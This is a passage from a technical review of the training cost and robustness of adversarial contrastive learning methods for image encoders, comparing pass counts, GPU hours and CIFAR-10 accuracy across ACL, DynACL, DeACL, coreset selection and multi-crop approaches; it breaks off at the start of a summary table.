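The RoCL and AdvCL counts apply when the code computes the unattacked views once and reuses the result at every attack step. Running those views through the network again at each step raises the count. For RoCL's seven steps, this would add seven forward runs, equivalent to a little over two passes.

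On CIFAR-10, ACL takes 700 million passes over 1,000 epochs, while supervised PGD-10 takes 110 million over 200 epochs. Plain SimCLR, which uses no attack, takes 100 million over 1,000 epochs, almost as many as supervised PGD-10.

Counting passes also helps in judging which parts of a method are worth their computation. Jiang and colleagues tried a version of ACL that attacks only one view and contrasts it with the other, clean one, which takes seven passes instead of 14. They then trained the whole network adversarially with labels, starting from each encoder. The one-view version reached 52.11% robust accuracy and the full version 52.82%, against 49.36% from random weights. The one-view version therefore achieved about four fifths of the full version's gain with half the passes. A third version, which attacks both views and leaves out the clean pair, takes 12 passes and did worse than either,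 at 50.12%.

Fan and colleagues made a similar comparison within AdvCL, using standard linear fine-tuning, which freezes the encoder and trains only a linear classifier on clean images. With ACL's four views in the contrastive term, the network reached 43.51% accuracy under PGD-20. With the attacked whole image and two clean views, it reached 50.19%, even though the contrastive term then takes eight passes instead of 14. Adding the fine-detail view took one more pass and raised accuracy by only 0.26 points. The pseudo-label term takes six of AdvCL's 15 passes, and removing it lowered robust accuracy by 1.6 points and clean accuracy by 3.1.

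### Why the runs last 1,000 epochs

Jiang and colleagues took their optimiser settings and their training length of 1,000 epochs from SimCLR. They used batches of 512 images and shortened the attack to five steps to speed up convergence. The later methods also trained for 1,000 epochs.

It makes sense that contrastive training is slow, because it learns classes only indirectly. Supervised training gives two photographs of cats the same label, whereas the contrastive loss uses no labels and even pushes the two photographs apart. Luo and colleagues, drawing on earlier theory, explain that classes still emerge because strong augmentation makes views of different images overlap. A tight crop of one cat can look much like a tight crop of another, so pulling together the views of each image also pulls the cats together. This takes many different crops, and each epoch supplies only two per image.

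*Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness* (Zhang et al., 2022) estimates the combined slowdown by multiplying two factors. If label-free learning needs $M$ times as many iterations as supervised learning, and the attack makes each iteration $N$ times slower, doing both together takes $M \times N$ times as long as standard supervised training. The paper's method, DeACL, separates label-free learning from adversarial training so that the factors add instead.

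Few experiments show how much of the schedule is necessary. The best evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who ran their ablation studies for 500 epochs. RoCL then scored 82.12% on clean images and 38.05% under PGD at 8/255, compared with 83.71% and 40.27% after 1,000 epochs. Robust accuracy was about two points lower after the shorter run, but some of that loss may come from the linear classifier, which also trained for fewer epochs.

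In these shorter runs, robust accuracy fell to 34.98% when the batch size increased from 512 to 1,024 images. Chen and colleagues found the opposite for SimCLR without an attack, though Kim and colleagues also found that the best $\lambda$ depends on the batch size.

Early stopping saves compute in supervised training without reducing robustness, but in contrastive training every epoch saved is likely to reduce it. Luo and colleagues plotted robust accuracy over whole runs and found that it rose to the end with ACL, while a supervised run lost 12 points after about epoch 100. With their own method, DynACL, it was still rising after 2,000 epochs. Contrastive runs therefore don't seem to suffer from robust overfitting.

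### Augmentation strength and DynACL

Strong augmentation helps the network find classes without labels, but Luo and colleagues found that it also harms robustness. They give two reasons, both from measurements on CIFAR-10:

- The training images no longer resemble the test images. By a standard measure of distance between two sets of data, SimCLR's augmentations put the training set about six times as far from the test set as the mild crops and flips of supervised training do.
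- Images of different classes can become identical. In supervised training, any two images from different classes differ by more than 16/255 in at least one pixel, so a network can in principle resist attacks of 8/255 on both. A tight crop can leave only plain black or white background, and then no classifier can tell the two images apart.

To test this, they scaled all augmentations by a single strength $s$. At $s = 1$, a crop may keep as little as 10% of the image, and colour changes are frequent. At $s = 0$, only horizontal flips remain. With full-strength augmentation, ACL reached 37.62% accuracy under AutoAttack after standard linear fine-tuning. Fixing the strength at 0.5 raised this to 41.79%, but weaker augmentation lowered clean accuracy.

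DynACL therefore starts with strong augmentation and weakens it during the run. In a run of $T$ epochs, the strength at epoch $t$ is

$$s(t) = 1 - \frac{K}{T}\left\lfloor \frac{t}{K} \right\rfloor$$

where $K$ is the number of epochs between changes (not the number of attack steps). With $T = 1{,}000$ and $K = 50$, the strength falls by 0.05 every 50 epochs. The loss shifts as well, from equal weights on the clean and attacked pairs to

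$$(1-w)\,\ell(a,b) + (1+w)\,\ell(\tilde a,\tilde b), \qquad w = \tfrac{2}{3}\,(1-s).$$

DynACL raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 45.04%. Its accuracy on clean images was 77.41%, about two points below ACL's. DynACL also uses two techniques from newer contrastive methods: a slowly updated copy of the encoder, and blocking the gradient through one branch. These account for little of the gain, because the changing schedule alone reached 44.92%. The exact value of $K$ made less than a point of difference.

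DynACL uses the same attack and four views as ACL, so its improvement over ACL takes almost no extra computation. Luo and colleagues measured a training time of 29.4 hours for DynACL and 32.7 hours for ACL on one RTX 3090, and they attribute the saving to the blocked gradient.

An extended version, DynACL++, clusters the finished encoder's outputs into pseudo-labels, then uses them to train a classifier for 10 epochs and the whole network adversarially for 25. This took another 0.9 hours and raised accuracy to 46.46% under AutoAttack and 79.81% on clean images. Applying the same step to plain ACL gave 43.24%, so it is worth adding to an already trained encoder.

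Because the augmentation strength depends on $t/T$, stopping a 1,000-epoch DynACL run halfway would leave it at $s = 0.5$, before most of the benefit appears. A shorter run needs a schedule compressed to fit its length from the start.

AdvCL's attack on the whole image probably helps for the same reason. AdvCL uses strong crops only for the clean views, where they help the network find classes, and trains robustness on images like those in the test set.

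### Measured times on CIFAR-10

Fan and colleagues timed the methods with a ResNet-18 on a machine with four TITAN Xp GPUs. The last three columns are calculated from their numbers.

| Training | Time per epoch | Epochs | Total | Per epoch, relative to supervised | Total, relative to supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 69.55 s | 200 | 3.9 h | 1 | 1 |
| RoCL | 123.15 s | 1,000 | 34.2 h | 1.8 | 8.9 |
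| ACL | 126.8 s | 1,000 | 35.2 h | 1.8 | 9.1 |
| AdvCL | 377.89 s | 1,000 | 105.0 h | 5.4 | 27.2 |

ACL takes about nine times as long as supervised training because each epoch takes 1.8 times as long and it runs for five times as many epochs. If ACL could reach the same result in 200 epochs, it would take about 7 hours, compared with 3.9 for supervised training. The 1.8-fold increase per epoch is roughly what we would expect from the number of passes, since ACL's 14 passes are 2.3 times as many as supervised PGD-5 uses and 1.3 times as many as PGD-10 uses.

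Based on the number of passes through the network, RoCL should take about 70% as long as ACL, but it took 97% as long. Running the unattacked view through the network again at every attack step would explain most of the difference. If that is the cause, saving the output for that view and reusing it would make RoCL faster without changing the method.

AdvCL's extra time over ACL is harder to explain, because AdvCL makes 15 passes, only one more than ACL. Fan and colleagues attribute the extra time to the additional views and the pseudo-label term, but these can't triple the number of passes unless the code repeats a lot of work.

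*Efficient Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Robustness-Aware Coreset Selection* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides a check on different hardware, a single RTX A5000. ACL took 42.8 hours and supervised PGD training took 5.2, a ratio of 8.2. DynACL took 42.9 hours, which confirms that changing the augmentation adds almost no training time.

ACL took 21.7 hours with one attack step instead of five. The resulting encoder had no robustness (0.00% under AutoAttack), but comparing the two runs shows how long the attack and the update each took. The four extra steps took 21.1 hours, or 2.6 hours per step for each view. Subtracting the time for all the attack steps leaves 16.4 hours for the update of four views, or 4.1 hours each. An attack step therefore took 64% as long as a training pass, close to the predicted two thirds.

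At these rates, 200 epochs of supervised adversarial training on the same card would take 4.5 hours with PGD-7 and 6.1 hours with PGD-10. The measured time, 5.2 hours, falls between the two. Plain SimCLR would take about 8 hours for 1,000 epochs, longer than supervised adversarial training.

### Compared with standard contrastive learning

For someone who already plans to train without labels, the relevant comparison is with contrastive learning without attacks. By the pass count, ACL should take seven times as long as SimCLR for the same number of epochs, or 5.3 times as long if each attack step takes two thirds as long as a pass.

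Xu and colleagues report training times for a wide ResNet on ImageNet-1K, a set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, which they shrank to 32 × 32 pixels. Standard contrastive learning took 147.4 hours on four A5000 cards. They estimated that ACL would take 650.2 hours, or 4.4 times as long. This ratio is lower than the 5.3 expected from counting passes, probably because of the time spent loading and augmenting images. If that took about as long as half a pass per image, it would account for the difference.

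ACL would take an estimated 27 days, or 2,600 GPU-hours. Xu and colleagues judged this unmanageable and never trained on the full dataset, so their work doesn't show how robust the encoder would have been.

Supervised PGD training of the same network on this dataset took them 341.7 hours, so ACL would take only 1.9 times as long, compared with 8.2 times on CIFAR-10. The ratio is probably lower because they planned 200 epochs for ACL on ImageNet-1K instead of 1,000. The eightfold or ninefold ratio therefore describes the usual CIFAR-10 recipes and is not a general rule.

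### Why published times disagree

The published times for these methods on CIFAR-10 all refer to 1,000 epochs with a ResNet-18, yet they differ widely.

| Measured by | Hardware | RoCL | ACL | DynACL | AdvCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 2 × RTX 2080 | 41.7 h | – | – | – |
| Fan and colleagues | 4 × TITAN Xp | 34.2 h | 35.2 h | – | 105.0 h |
| Luo and colleagues | 1 × RTX 3090 | – | 32.7 h | 29.4 h | 105.0 h |
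| Xu and colleagues | 1 × A5000 | – | 42.8 h | 42.9 h | 57.8 h |

The three similar times for ACL represent very different amounts of hardware. Fan and colleagues write that they ran all experiments on four TITAN Xp cards. Their 35.2-hour run almost certainly used all four, because a single TITAN Xp has less than half the nominal speed of an A5000 and could hardly have finished sooner than the A5000 did. That makes about 141 GPU-hours, compared with 33 for the RTX 3090 and 43 for the A5000. The RTX 3090 is nominally about 28% faster than the A5000, which accounts for nearly all of the difference between those two.

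RoCL's two training times come to 83 GPU-hours on the RTX 2080 cards and 137 on the TITAN Xp cards. Splitting a run across cards also adds delays. Kim and colleagues share batch-normalisation statistics between their GPUs, which can require the GPUs to exchange data in every forward pass, including those of the attack.

Software affects training time most for AdvCL. Fan and colleagues found that AdvCL took three times as long as ACL, but Xu and colleagues, who put AdvCL's loss into their ACL training procedure, found that it took only 1.35 times as long. The smaller ratio is much closer to the one expected from the pass count. It therefore makes sense to time a few epochs of AdvCL with one's own code before accepting the threefold figure.

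The time from Luo and colleagues matches the time from Fan and colleagues to the first decimal, although one is for a single RTX 3090 and the other for four TITAN Xp cards. The match may be a coincidence, or Luo and colleagues' number may come from the earlier table. Either way, their 105.0 hours is weak support for the threefold ratio.

Comparing training times as ratios within a single study is more reliable than comparing hours across studies. ACL took 9.1 times as long as supervised training in one study and 8.2 times as long in the other, even though the studies used different hardware.

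### Robustness compared with supervised training

On CIFAR-10, all this computation mostly doesn't produce a more robust network, which makes it harder to justify. The table shows the accuracies that Fan and colleagues and Luo and colleagues report after standard linear fine-tuning.

| Training | Clean (Fan) | AutoAttack (Fan) | Clean (Luo) | AutoAttack (Luo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 79.77% | 42.22% | 84.35% | 46.23% |
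| RoCL | 79.90% | 28.38% | 77.90% | 26.12% |
| ACL | 77.88% | 39.13% | 79.32% | 37.62% |
| AdvCL, pseudo-labels from ImageNet encoder | 80.85% | 42.57% | 80.85% | 42.57% |
| AdvCL, pseudo-labels from CIFAR-10 encoder | – | – | 73.23% | 37.46% |
| DynACL | – | – | 77.41% | 45.04% |
| DynACL++ | – | – | 79.81% | 46.46% |

ACL took eight or nine times as long as supervised training, and its robust accuracy was three to nine points lower. Adding the attack still makes an encoder much more robust than contrastive learning alone. Kim and colleagues measured 91.25% clean accuracy for a SimCLR encoder but only 0.63% accuracy under PGD.

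Whether AdvCL matches supervised training depends on the baseline. It beat the supervised network in Fan et al. by 0.35 points but trailed the one in Luo et al. by 3.7 points. Luo et al. used the tuned settings from Pang et al.

AdvCL's pseudo-labels come from an ImageNet encoder, so they also bring in information from outside CIFAR-10. When Luo and colleagues replaced that encoder with one trained on CIFAR-10, AdvCL was no more robust than ACL. Fan and colleagues had tried a similar replacement and lost almost no accuracy, reaching 80.34% on clean images and 50.10% under PGD-20. The results are hard to reconcile because the clean accuracies differ by seven points.

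The choice of attack matters in these comparisons. Kim and colleagues reported 40.27% accuracy for RoCL under PGD-20, only four points below their supervised network, and described the robustness as comparable. Fan and colleagues got a similar 39.54% for RoCL under PGD-20 but only 28.38% under AutoAttack. AdvCL's accuracy was also eight points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20, while the supervised network's was two points lower. PGD therefore overestimates the robustness of some contrastive encoders far more than that of supervised ones. Fan and colleagues also used PGD to measure the gains from AdvCL's individual parts, so those gains may be overstated too.

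The same caution applies to RoCL's results against kinds of attack it did not train on. Against an attack that limited the sum of all pixel changes to 12, rather than limiting the largest single change, RoCL kept 76.17% accuracy and the supervised network kept 55.74%. If that advantage holds up in stronger tests, it is one benefit of the longer training.

DynACL++ is the only one of these methods to match a well-tuned supervised network on CIFAR-10. Its 0.23-point lead under AutoAttack is negligible, and its clean accuracy is 4.5 points lower. On CIFAR-100 it trails the supervised network, with 20.05% against 23.27%.

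Contrastive training helps when labels are scarce. STL-10, a set of larger photographs, has 5,000 labelled training images and 100,000 unlabelled ones. On this dataset, Luo and colleagues measured 29.21% accuracy under AutoAttack for supervised training and 46.59% for DynACL, while clean accuracy rose from 49.38% to 69.67%. Xu and colleagues report that such a DynACL run takes 74.7 hours.

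## Making label-free robust training cheaper

ACL uses ten of its 14 passes on each image for the attack. Replacing the several attack steps with one worked in supervised training, but in its simplest form it fails completely here. Most of the methods that work keep a multi-step attack and run it on fewer images, on fewer views or for fewer epochs. The best of them cut a CIFAR-10 run from nearly two days to about half a day.

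### One attack step destroys the robustness

Xu and colleagues ran ACL and DynACL for the usual 1,000 epochs with the single-step attack of Wong and colleagues, using a step size of 10/255 and a budget of 8/255. The table gives the results after standard linear fine-tuning.

| Training | Time on one A5000 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL, five steps | 42.8 h | 78.87% | 39.19% |
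| ACL, one step | 21.7 h | 86.70% | 0.00% |
| DynACL, five steps | 42.9 h | 75.39% | 45.05% |
| DynACL, one step | 21.8 h | 83.89% | 1.02% |

Training the linear classifier on attacked images instead of clean ones didn't help much. Robust accuracy was then 0.11% for ACL and 3.27% for DynACL.

This looks like catastrophic overfitting. Clean accuracy rose by about eight points, and it jumps similarly when supervised runs collapse. Xu and colleagues report only the final scores, so the encoders may have been robust earlier in the run. If they were, regular checks with a multi-step attack would have found a usable checkpoint.

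Supervised training has several remedies for this collapse, but Xu and colleagues, who knew of no earlier work on FGSM in ACL, did not test them. N-FGSM would be easy to adapt to ACL because it changes only the starting noise and the clipping. A two-step attack might also work, since it never collapsed in the supervised runs of Teymourian and colleagues. Judging by the times above, it would cut ACL's training time by 37%, to about 27 hours. In *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning*, Ghofrani and Jamshidi (2025) have since applied free training, which reuses the gradients of each weight update for the attack, to label-free training with SimCLR. Their encoder kept some robustness.

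Even with a perfect single-step attack, ACL would still be slow, because the weight updates alone take about 16 hours, three times as long as the whole supervised run of Xu and colleagues. Larger savings have to come from something other than a faster attack.

### DeACL: contrastive learning first, robustness second

DeACL, the method of Zhang and colleagues, splits the work into two stages.

In the first stage, an encoder $f_1$ learns by ordinary SimCLR for 1,000 epochs with no attack. Its output for an image, $z_1 = f_1(x)$, then serves as a target vector, much as a label would. In the second stage, $f_1$ stays frozen and a second encoder $f_2$ learns to reproduce these targets robustly. Let $d(u,v)$ be a loss that falls as the angle between two vectors closes. The attack takes five steps of 2/255 to find an image $\tilde x$ that raises $d(f_2(\tilde x), z_1)$, and the update then minimises

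$$d\big(f_2(x),\,z_1\big) + \lambda\, d\big(f_2(\tilde x),\,f_2(x)\big), \qquad \lambda = 2.$$

The first term trains $f_2$ to match the frozen encoder's output on the clean image. The second keeps $f_2$'s output stable when the image is attacked. The loss has the same structure as TRADES, but uses target vectors instead of labels and angles between vectors instead of the KL divergence.

When the stages are separate, the slowdowns from label-free learning ($M$) and from the attack ($N$) add instead of multiplying. In the paper's example, $M = 10$ and $N = 7$, so training takes 17 times as long as standard supervised training rather than 70 times.

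This assumes that the second stage needs no more epochs than supervised training, which seems to be true. A contrastive encoder has to learn the classes from many overlapping crops, but $f_2$ has a target for every image from the start. The training curves in the supplement by Zhang and colleagues run to about 100 epochs.

Counting passes gives a more exact estimate. The first stage takes two passes per image in each of 1,000 epochs, or 2,000 in total. Each epoch of the second stage takes five passes for the attack, two for the update and one forward run of the frozen encoder, which comes to about 730 passes over 100 epochs. The two stages together take about 2,700 passes per image, against 14,000 for ACL, a ratio of 5.1. If an attack step takes only two thirds as much computation as a full pass, the ratio is 4.2. Most of the reduction comes from the attack, which takes 500 passes per image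 instead of 10,000.

### Checking DeACL's reported time

Zhang and colleagues report these figures for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, after standard linear fine-tuning.

| Method | GPUs | GPU-days | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL | 1 | 2.65 | 77.88% | 39.13% |
| AdvCL | 4 | 12.60 | 80.85% | 42.57% |
| DeACL | 1 | 0.45 | 80.17% | 45.31% |

They label the 0.45 days "total training time" in one graph but never say outright that it includes the first stage. It probably does. At the speeds Xu and colleagues measured on an A5000, 1,000 epochs of SimCLR would take about 8 hours and the second stage a little over 2, for a total close to 0.45 days (10.8 hours). If the second stage alone took that long, the card would have to be almost five times slower than an A5000.

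The comparison with ACL is less certain. Zhang and colleagues list the number of GPUs for each method but not the GPU model. Their time for ACL, about 64 hours, is roughly 50% longer than the 42.8 hours Xu and colleagues report, so the two methods may have run on different cards or with code of different quality. The accuracies for ACL and AdvCL match those of Fan and colleagues to two decimal places, which suggests that Zhang and colleagues copied them. By the reported times, ACL takes 5.9 times as long as DeACL, but the pass count supports a factor of four or five.

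That is still a large saving. DeACL is about as robust as DynACL, which Luo and colleagues measured at 45.04%, and its clean accuracy is nearly three points higher. On CIFAR-100 it reached 20.34% under AutoAttack, compared with 16.33% for ACL. As with AdvCL, PGD overstates its robustness. Its CIFAR-10 accuracy was 53.95% under PGD-20, almost nine points higher than under AutoAttack.

### Why separate stages also help robustness

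The two kinds of training want different settings, and a method with a single stage has to compromise. Zhang and colleagues changed one setting of the second stage at a time:

| Second stage | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| As published | 45.31% |
| $f_2$ starts from random weights instead of those of $f_1$ | 44.63% |
| With a projection head | 42.48% |
| Attacked image pulled straight towards $z_1$ | 41.50% |
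| Weight decay of 0.000001 instead of 0.0005 | 34.77% |
| With a contrastive term | 34.18% |
| KL divergence instead of angles | 10.55% |
| Strong augmentation of the attacked images | 7.62% |

ACL uses low weight decay, a projection head, a contrastive term and strong augmentation. All four lowered robustness here, and the settings of ordinary supervised adversarial training worked best. This is consistent with Luo and colleagues' finding that strong augmentation harms robustness, but it doesn't prove that ACL would improve with other settings, since its encoder still has to learn to separate the classes without labels.

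The first stage now accounts for almost three quarters of the passes, so it is the best place to reduce computation. Someone who already has a contrastive encoder for the dataset can skip this stage and add robustness with about 730 passes per image, a third of the number needed for 200 epochs of supervised PGD-10. The results depend somewhat on the encoder. The final network reached 46.29% accuracy under AutoAttack with MoCo v2, another contrastive method, and 41.31% with Barlow Twins, which uses no negative pairs.

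### Attacking one image instead of two views

Fang, He and colleagues (2025), in *3SAT*, kept a single stage but halved the attack. ACL attacks both augmented views, while 3SAT attacks only the original image $x$. It builds on BYOL, a label-free method in which an encoder learns to predict the output of a slowly updated copy of itself. The loss at epoch $t$ of a run of $T$ epochs is

$$\ell(a,b) + s(t)\,\ell(x,\tilde x), \qquad s(t) = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{t-W}{T-W}\right),$$

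where $\ell$ is the squared distance between the predicted and the actual output, both scaled to length one. For the first $W$ epochs the attack has no weight, and after that its weight rises steadily to one. Without this ramp, training collapsed. An image and its attacked copy look almost identical, so an encoder that knows nothing yet can satisfy the second term by giving every image the same output.

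Each epoch takes five passes for the attack, two for the views that carry gradients and two forward runs of the slow copy, or about 7.7 passes compared with ACL's 14. Training reportedly takes 14.3 hours on one RTX 3090, compared with 29.4 for DynACL and 32.7 for ACL. The DynACL and ACL times are identical to those Luo and colleagues published, so Fang and colleagues may not have timed the older methods again. A saving of about half is still plausible, because the method needs about half as many passes as ACL.

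The accuracy is harder to believe. After standard linear fine-tuning, Fang and colleagues report 89.14% on clean images and 49.73% under AutoAttack, compared with 84.35% and 46.23% for the well-tuned supervised network of Luo and colleagues. They report a larger lead after full fine-tuning. These results may be right, but supervised training usually does better than label-free training, so a second team needs to reproduce them.

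A small CIFAR-100 experiment in the same paper suggests a way to reduce computation further. Fang and colleagues varied $W$, the number of epochs before the attack gains any weight.

| Epochs without attack, of 1,000 | 0 | 200 | 400 | 600 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 51.06% | 57.89% | 57.87% | 59.08% | 60.68% |
| Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | 24.96% | 28.04% | 29.01% | 28.86% | 27.14% |

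An encoder trained for 800 epochs with plain contrastive learning and then 200 with an attack came within a point of one trained for 200 plain epochs and then 800 with an attack. If the code skips the attack while its weight is zero, the later start needs about 2,600 passes per image instead of 6,400. As with DeACL, the encoder doesn't need the attack during the long phase in which it learns to tell classes apart, though Fang and colleagues don't make this point.

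### Robustness-aware coreset selection

Xu and colleagues kept ACL's loss and attack but trained on only part of the data. Their method, robustness-aware coreset selection (RCS), works without labels and picks a small subset of the training images that should help robustness most.

The criterion is how far an attack can move the network's output. For one image it is

$$\mathrm{RD}(x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} d\big(h(x+\delta),\,h(x)\big),$$

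where $h$ is the encoder with its projection head and $d$ is usually the KL divergence. The ideal subset is the one that, after training on it, gives the lowest total RD on a set of held-out images. Nobody can train on every possible subset to find out, so RCS looks only one weight update ahead and chooses greedily:

1. Split the training set into batches of 512, attack each batch and compute the gradient $g_B$ of its ACL loss.
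2. Compute the gradient $g_U$ of the total RD on the held-out images.
3. Add the batch with the largest product $g_U^\top g_B$ to the subset, and take a trial step along its gradient.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the subset is large enough.

A large product means the two gradients point the same way, so an update that lowers the batch's training loss also lowers RD. To save time, RCS computes gradients only for the projection head and uses three attack steps instead of five. Training starts with 100 epochs on all the data, because an untrained network gives uninformative gradients. After that, RCS chooses a new subset every 20 epochs.

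The paper also proves a bound on how far the greedy choice can fall short of the best subset. The proof adds a constant for every chosen image, so the possible shortfall grows with the size of the subset. The bound is therefore probably too loose to mean much in practice, and the experiments are better evidence of how well the greedy choice works.

| ACL on CIFAR-10, one A5000 | Time | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
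|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 42.8 h | 78.87% | 39.19% |
| RCS, 5% of images | 7.6 h | 72.56% | 32.49% |
| RCS, 10% | 9.3 h | 74.67% | 34.30% |
| RCS, 20% | 13.0 h | 75.96% | 37.21% |
| Random 20% | 11.8 h | 72.01% | 29.87% |
| RCS, 20%, after 300 full epochs | 19.6 h | 78.18% | 39.01% |

Selection adds 1.2 hours, or about 10%, to the time for a random subset. This is roughly as expected, since each of the 45 selections requires a three-step attack on the whole training set, which takes about half as long as a full epoch. Selecting every 10 epochs raised robust accuracy to 38.17% but took 15.6 hours.

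RCS works at least as well with DynACL. On CIFAR-10 it cut the time from 42.9 to 13.1 hours and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.05% to 44.32%. On STL-10, where label-free training is most useful, it cut the time from 74.7 to 22.9 hours, and robust accuracy fell from 46.51% to 43.27%.

### Is a good subset better than a short run?

Training on the full set for fewer epochs would also reduce the number of images processed. An RCS run with 20% of the data processes as many images as 280 epochs on the full set, but Xu and colleagues did not test ACL at that length. Their only control, a random subset, may be weak.

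Their supervised experiments give reason to suspect this. They applied RCS to a 120-epoch PGD-10 run that used all the data for the first 30 epochs.

| Supervised PGD-10 on CIFAR-10 | Time | Robust accuracy, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 314 min | 52.11% |
| RCS, 20% of images | 131 min | 50.87% |
| Random 20% | 119 min | 35.72% |

Both subset runs process about as many images as 48 ordinary epochs. Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with PGD-7 for 40 ordinary epochs and reached 50.69% robust accuracy under a stronger test. In supervised training, a short run on all the data therefore does about as well as RCS, and the random subset does far worse than it should for that amount of training.

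It is unclear whether the same is true without labels, where short runs lower accuracy more. RoCL lost about two points of robust accuracy when Kim and colleagues trained it for 500 epochs instead of 1,000, but none of these studies includes a full-data run shortened to 280. Anyone planning to use RCS could find out with one 12-hour run of ACL on the full data, using a learning-rate schedule that fits the shorter length.

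RCS's large gain from choosing among groups of 512 images is also a little surprising, because groups that large should be fairly similar on average. Using groups of 64 raised robust accuracy by only 0.27 points, even though smaller groups should let RCS be more selective.

### ACL on ImageNet-1K in 112 hours

RCS made it feasible for Xu and colleagues to run ACL on ImageNet-1K. They used the same wide ResNet and four A5000 cards as in their estimate for the full set, but trained on only 5% of the images after the warm-up. The run took 111.8 hours, or 447 GPU-hours, instead of the estimated 650.2 hours. It was also faster than contrastive learning on all the data without an attack, at 147.4 hours.

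The paper gives the warm-up as 200 epochs out of 200, which would leave no epochs for training on the subset. This must be a misprint. Training with a random subset of the same size took 94.3 hours, or 14.5% of the estimated 650 hours for the full run, which fits a warm-up of 20 epochs. Anyone who copied the printed setting would do the full run.

To test the encoder, Xu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on clean CIFAR-10 images. It scored 70.02% on clean images and 22.45% under AutoAttack, while the encoder from a random subset scored 68.75% and 15.89%, so the selection clearly helped. The run would not be worthwhile for CIFAR-10 alone, because ACL with RCS on CIFAR-10 itself reaches 37.21% under AutoAttack in 13 GPU-hours. A run this large makes sense only if several tasks can share the encoder.

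### More crops and fewer epochs

Contrastive training needs many epochs partly because each epoch supplies only two crops of an image. EMP-SSL, a label-free method from 2023, takes many crops at once. Let $Z_i$ hold the encoder's outputs for crop $i$ of every image in the batch, and let $\bar Z$ be the average over the crops. Training then maximises

$$\sum_i \left[\mathrm{Tr}\big(Z_i^\top \bar Z\big) + \tfrac12 \log\det\big(I + c\,Z_i Z_i^\top\big)\right]$$

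with a constant $c$. The first term pulls every crop of an image towards their shared average. The second spreads the outputs over many directions, which stops the encoder from giving all images the same output and makes negative pairs unnecessary.

Ghofrani and Jamshidi added a separate five-step attack on each crop. They then replaced that attack with free training, which makes $m$ updates on each batch, and called the result CF-AMC-SSL. They ran all timings with a ResNet-18 on a single A6000. The pass counts below are calculated from their settings, counting one pass per crop for each attack step and each update.

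| Training on CIFAR-10 | Crops | Epochs | Passes per image | Time | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, PGD-5 | 2 | 500 | 6,000 | 934 min | 72.86% | 16.81% |
| EMP-SSL, PGD-5 | 16 | 30 | 2,880 | 530 min | 76.55% | 28.49% |
| SimCLR, free, $m=3$ | 2 | 167 | 1,002 | 157 min | 70.25% | 24.50% |
| SimCLR, free, $m=5$ | 2 | 100 | 1,000 | 157 min | 69.97% | 30.84% |
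| CF-AMC-SSL, $m=3$ | 16 | 10 | 480 | 97 min | 75.78% | 33.34% |
| CF-AMC-SSL, $m=5$ | 16 | 6 | 480 | 97 min | 71.89% | 34.94% |
| Supervised, free, $m=3$ | 1 | 300 | 900 | 155 min | 82.63% | 16.27% |
| Supervised, free, $m=7$ | 1 | 300 | 2,100 | 360 min | 74.63% | 23.75% |

(The budget is 8/255. For the label-free methods, the linear classifier trained on attacked images.)

Training time is roughly proportional to the number of passes per image, at 156 to 202 minutes per 1,000 passes. ACL, which Xu and colleagues ran on an A5000, took 183 minutes per 1,000. The number of epochs is a misleading measure of how long training takes. CF-AMC-SSL uses 50 times fewer epochs than SimCLR with PGD but is only 9.6 times faster, because each of its epochs contains 16 crops and several replays.

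Most of that speed comes from free training, which cut SimCLR's training time from 934 to 157 minutes. Going from two crops to 16 then brought the time down to 97. SimCLR also became more robust with free training than with PGD-5, which is encouraging after the single-step attack failed in ACL. When Ghofrani and Jamshidi used patches of one fixed size instead of crops of varying size, the accuracy of EMP-SSL with PGD fell to 61% on clean images and 16.95% under PGD-20 for the same training time.

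### How far to trust the multi-crop results

The main problem is that the baselines score far lower than similar methods do elsewhere. Ghofrani and Jamshidi's baseline, SimCLR with a five-step attack, is essentially what RoCL and ACL do. Xu and colleagues measured 40.56% for ACL under AutoAttack with a classifier trained on attacked images. The SimCLR baseline scores 16.81%, although its classifier was also trained on attacked images and the test was weaker. With a classifier trained on clean images, the baseline scores 1.97%, while RoCL, after 500 epochs, reached 38.05% under PGD with the same kind of classifier.

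The supervised runs are just as weak. Pan and Yao trained a ResNet-18 with free training for 100 epochs in 33 minutes and measured 44.34% accuracy under AutoAttack. Robust overfitting may explain part of the gap, because 300 epochs with seven replays each make 2,100 weight updates per image, about ten times as many as in the original recipe. The paper's claim that CF-AMC-SSL beats supervised training holds only against these two runs.

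The AutoAttack results in the January 2025 preprint also contain errors:

- EMP-SSL's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises from 23.93% at a budget of 4/255 to 26.57% at 8/255. The larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does, so accuracy should fall. The first figure is probably a misprint, since PGD-20 at 4/255 gave 53.30%.
- On CIFAR-100, EMP-SSL's three AutoAttack scores are identical to its PGD-20 scores, which suggests a copying mistake.
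- At 16/255, SimCLR on CIFAR-10 scores 10.5% under AutoAttack but only 3.3% under PGD-20, although AutoAttack should be the stronger test.

The journal version is *An Empirical Study of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off and Training Efficiency* (Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi, 2025). Its abstract repeats the claims about speed and robustness but gives no numbers. The AutoAttack scores in the preprint's tables are worth checking against the journal's before use.

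If the preprint's figure for CF-AMC-SSL with $m = 5$ is right, the method reaches 30.14% accuracy under AutoAttack after 97 minutes of training. ACL with the same kind of classifier scores ten percentage points higher but takes about 26 times as long. CF-AMC-SSL could be useful for a quick trial on a new dataset, but it doesn't replace the slower methods.

### Choosing among the cheaper methods

These figures are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after standard linear fine-tuning, so CF-AMC-SSL is not among them.

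| Method | Passes per image | Time and card | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
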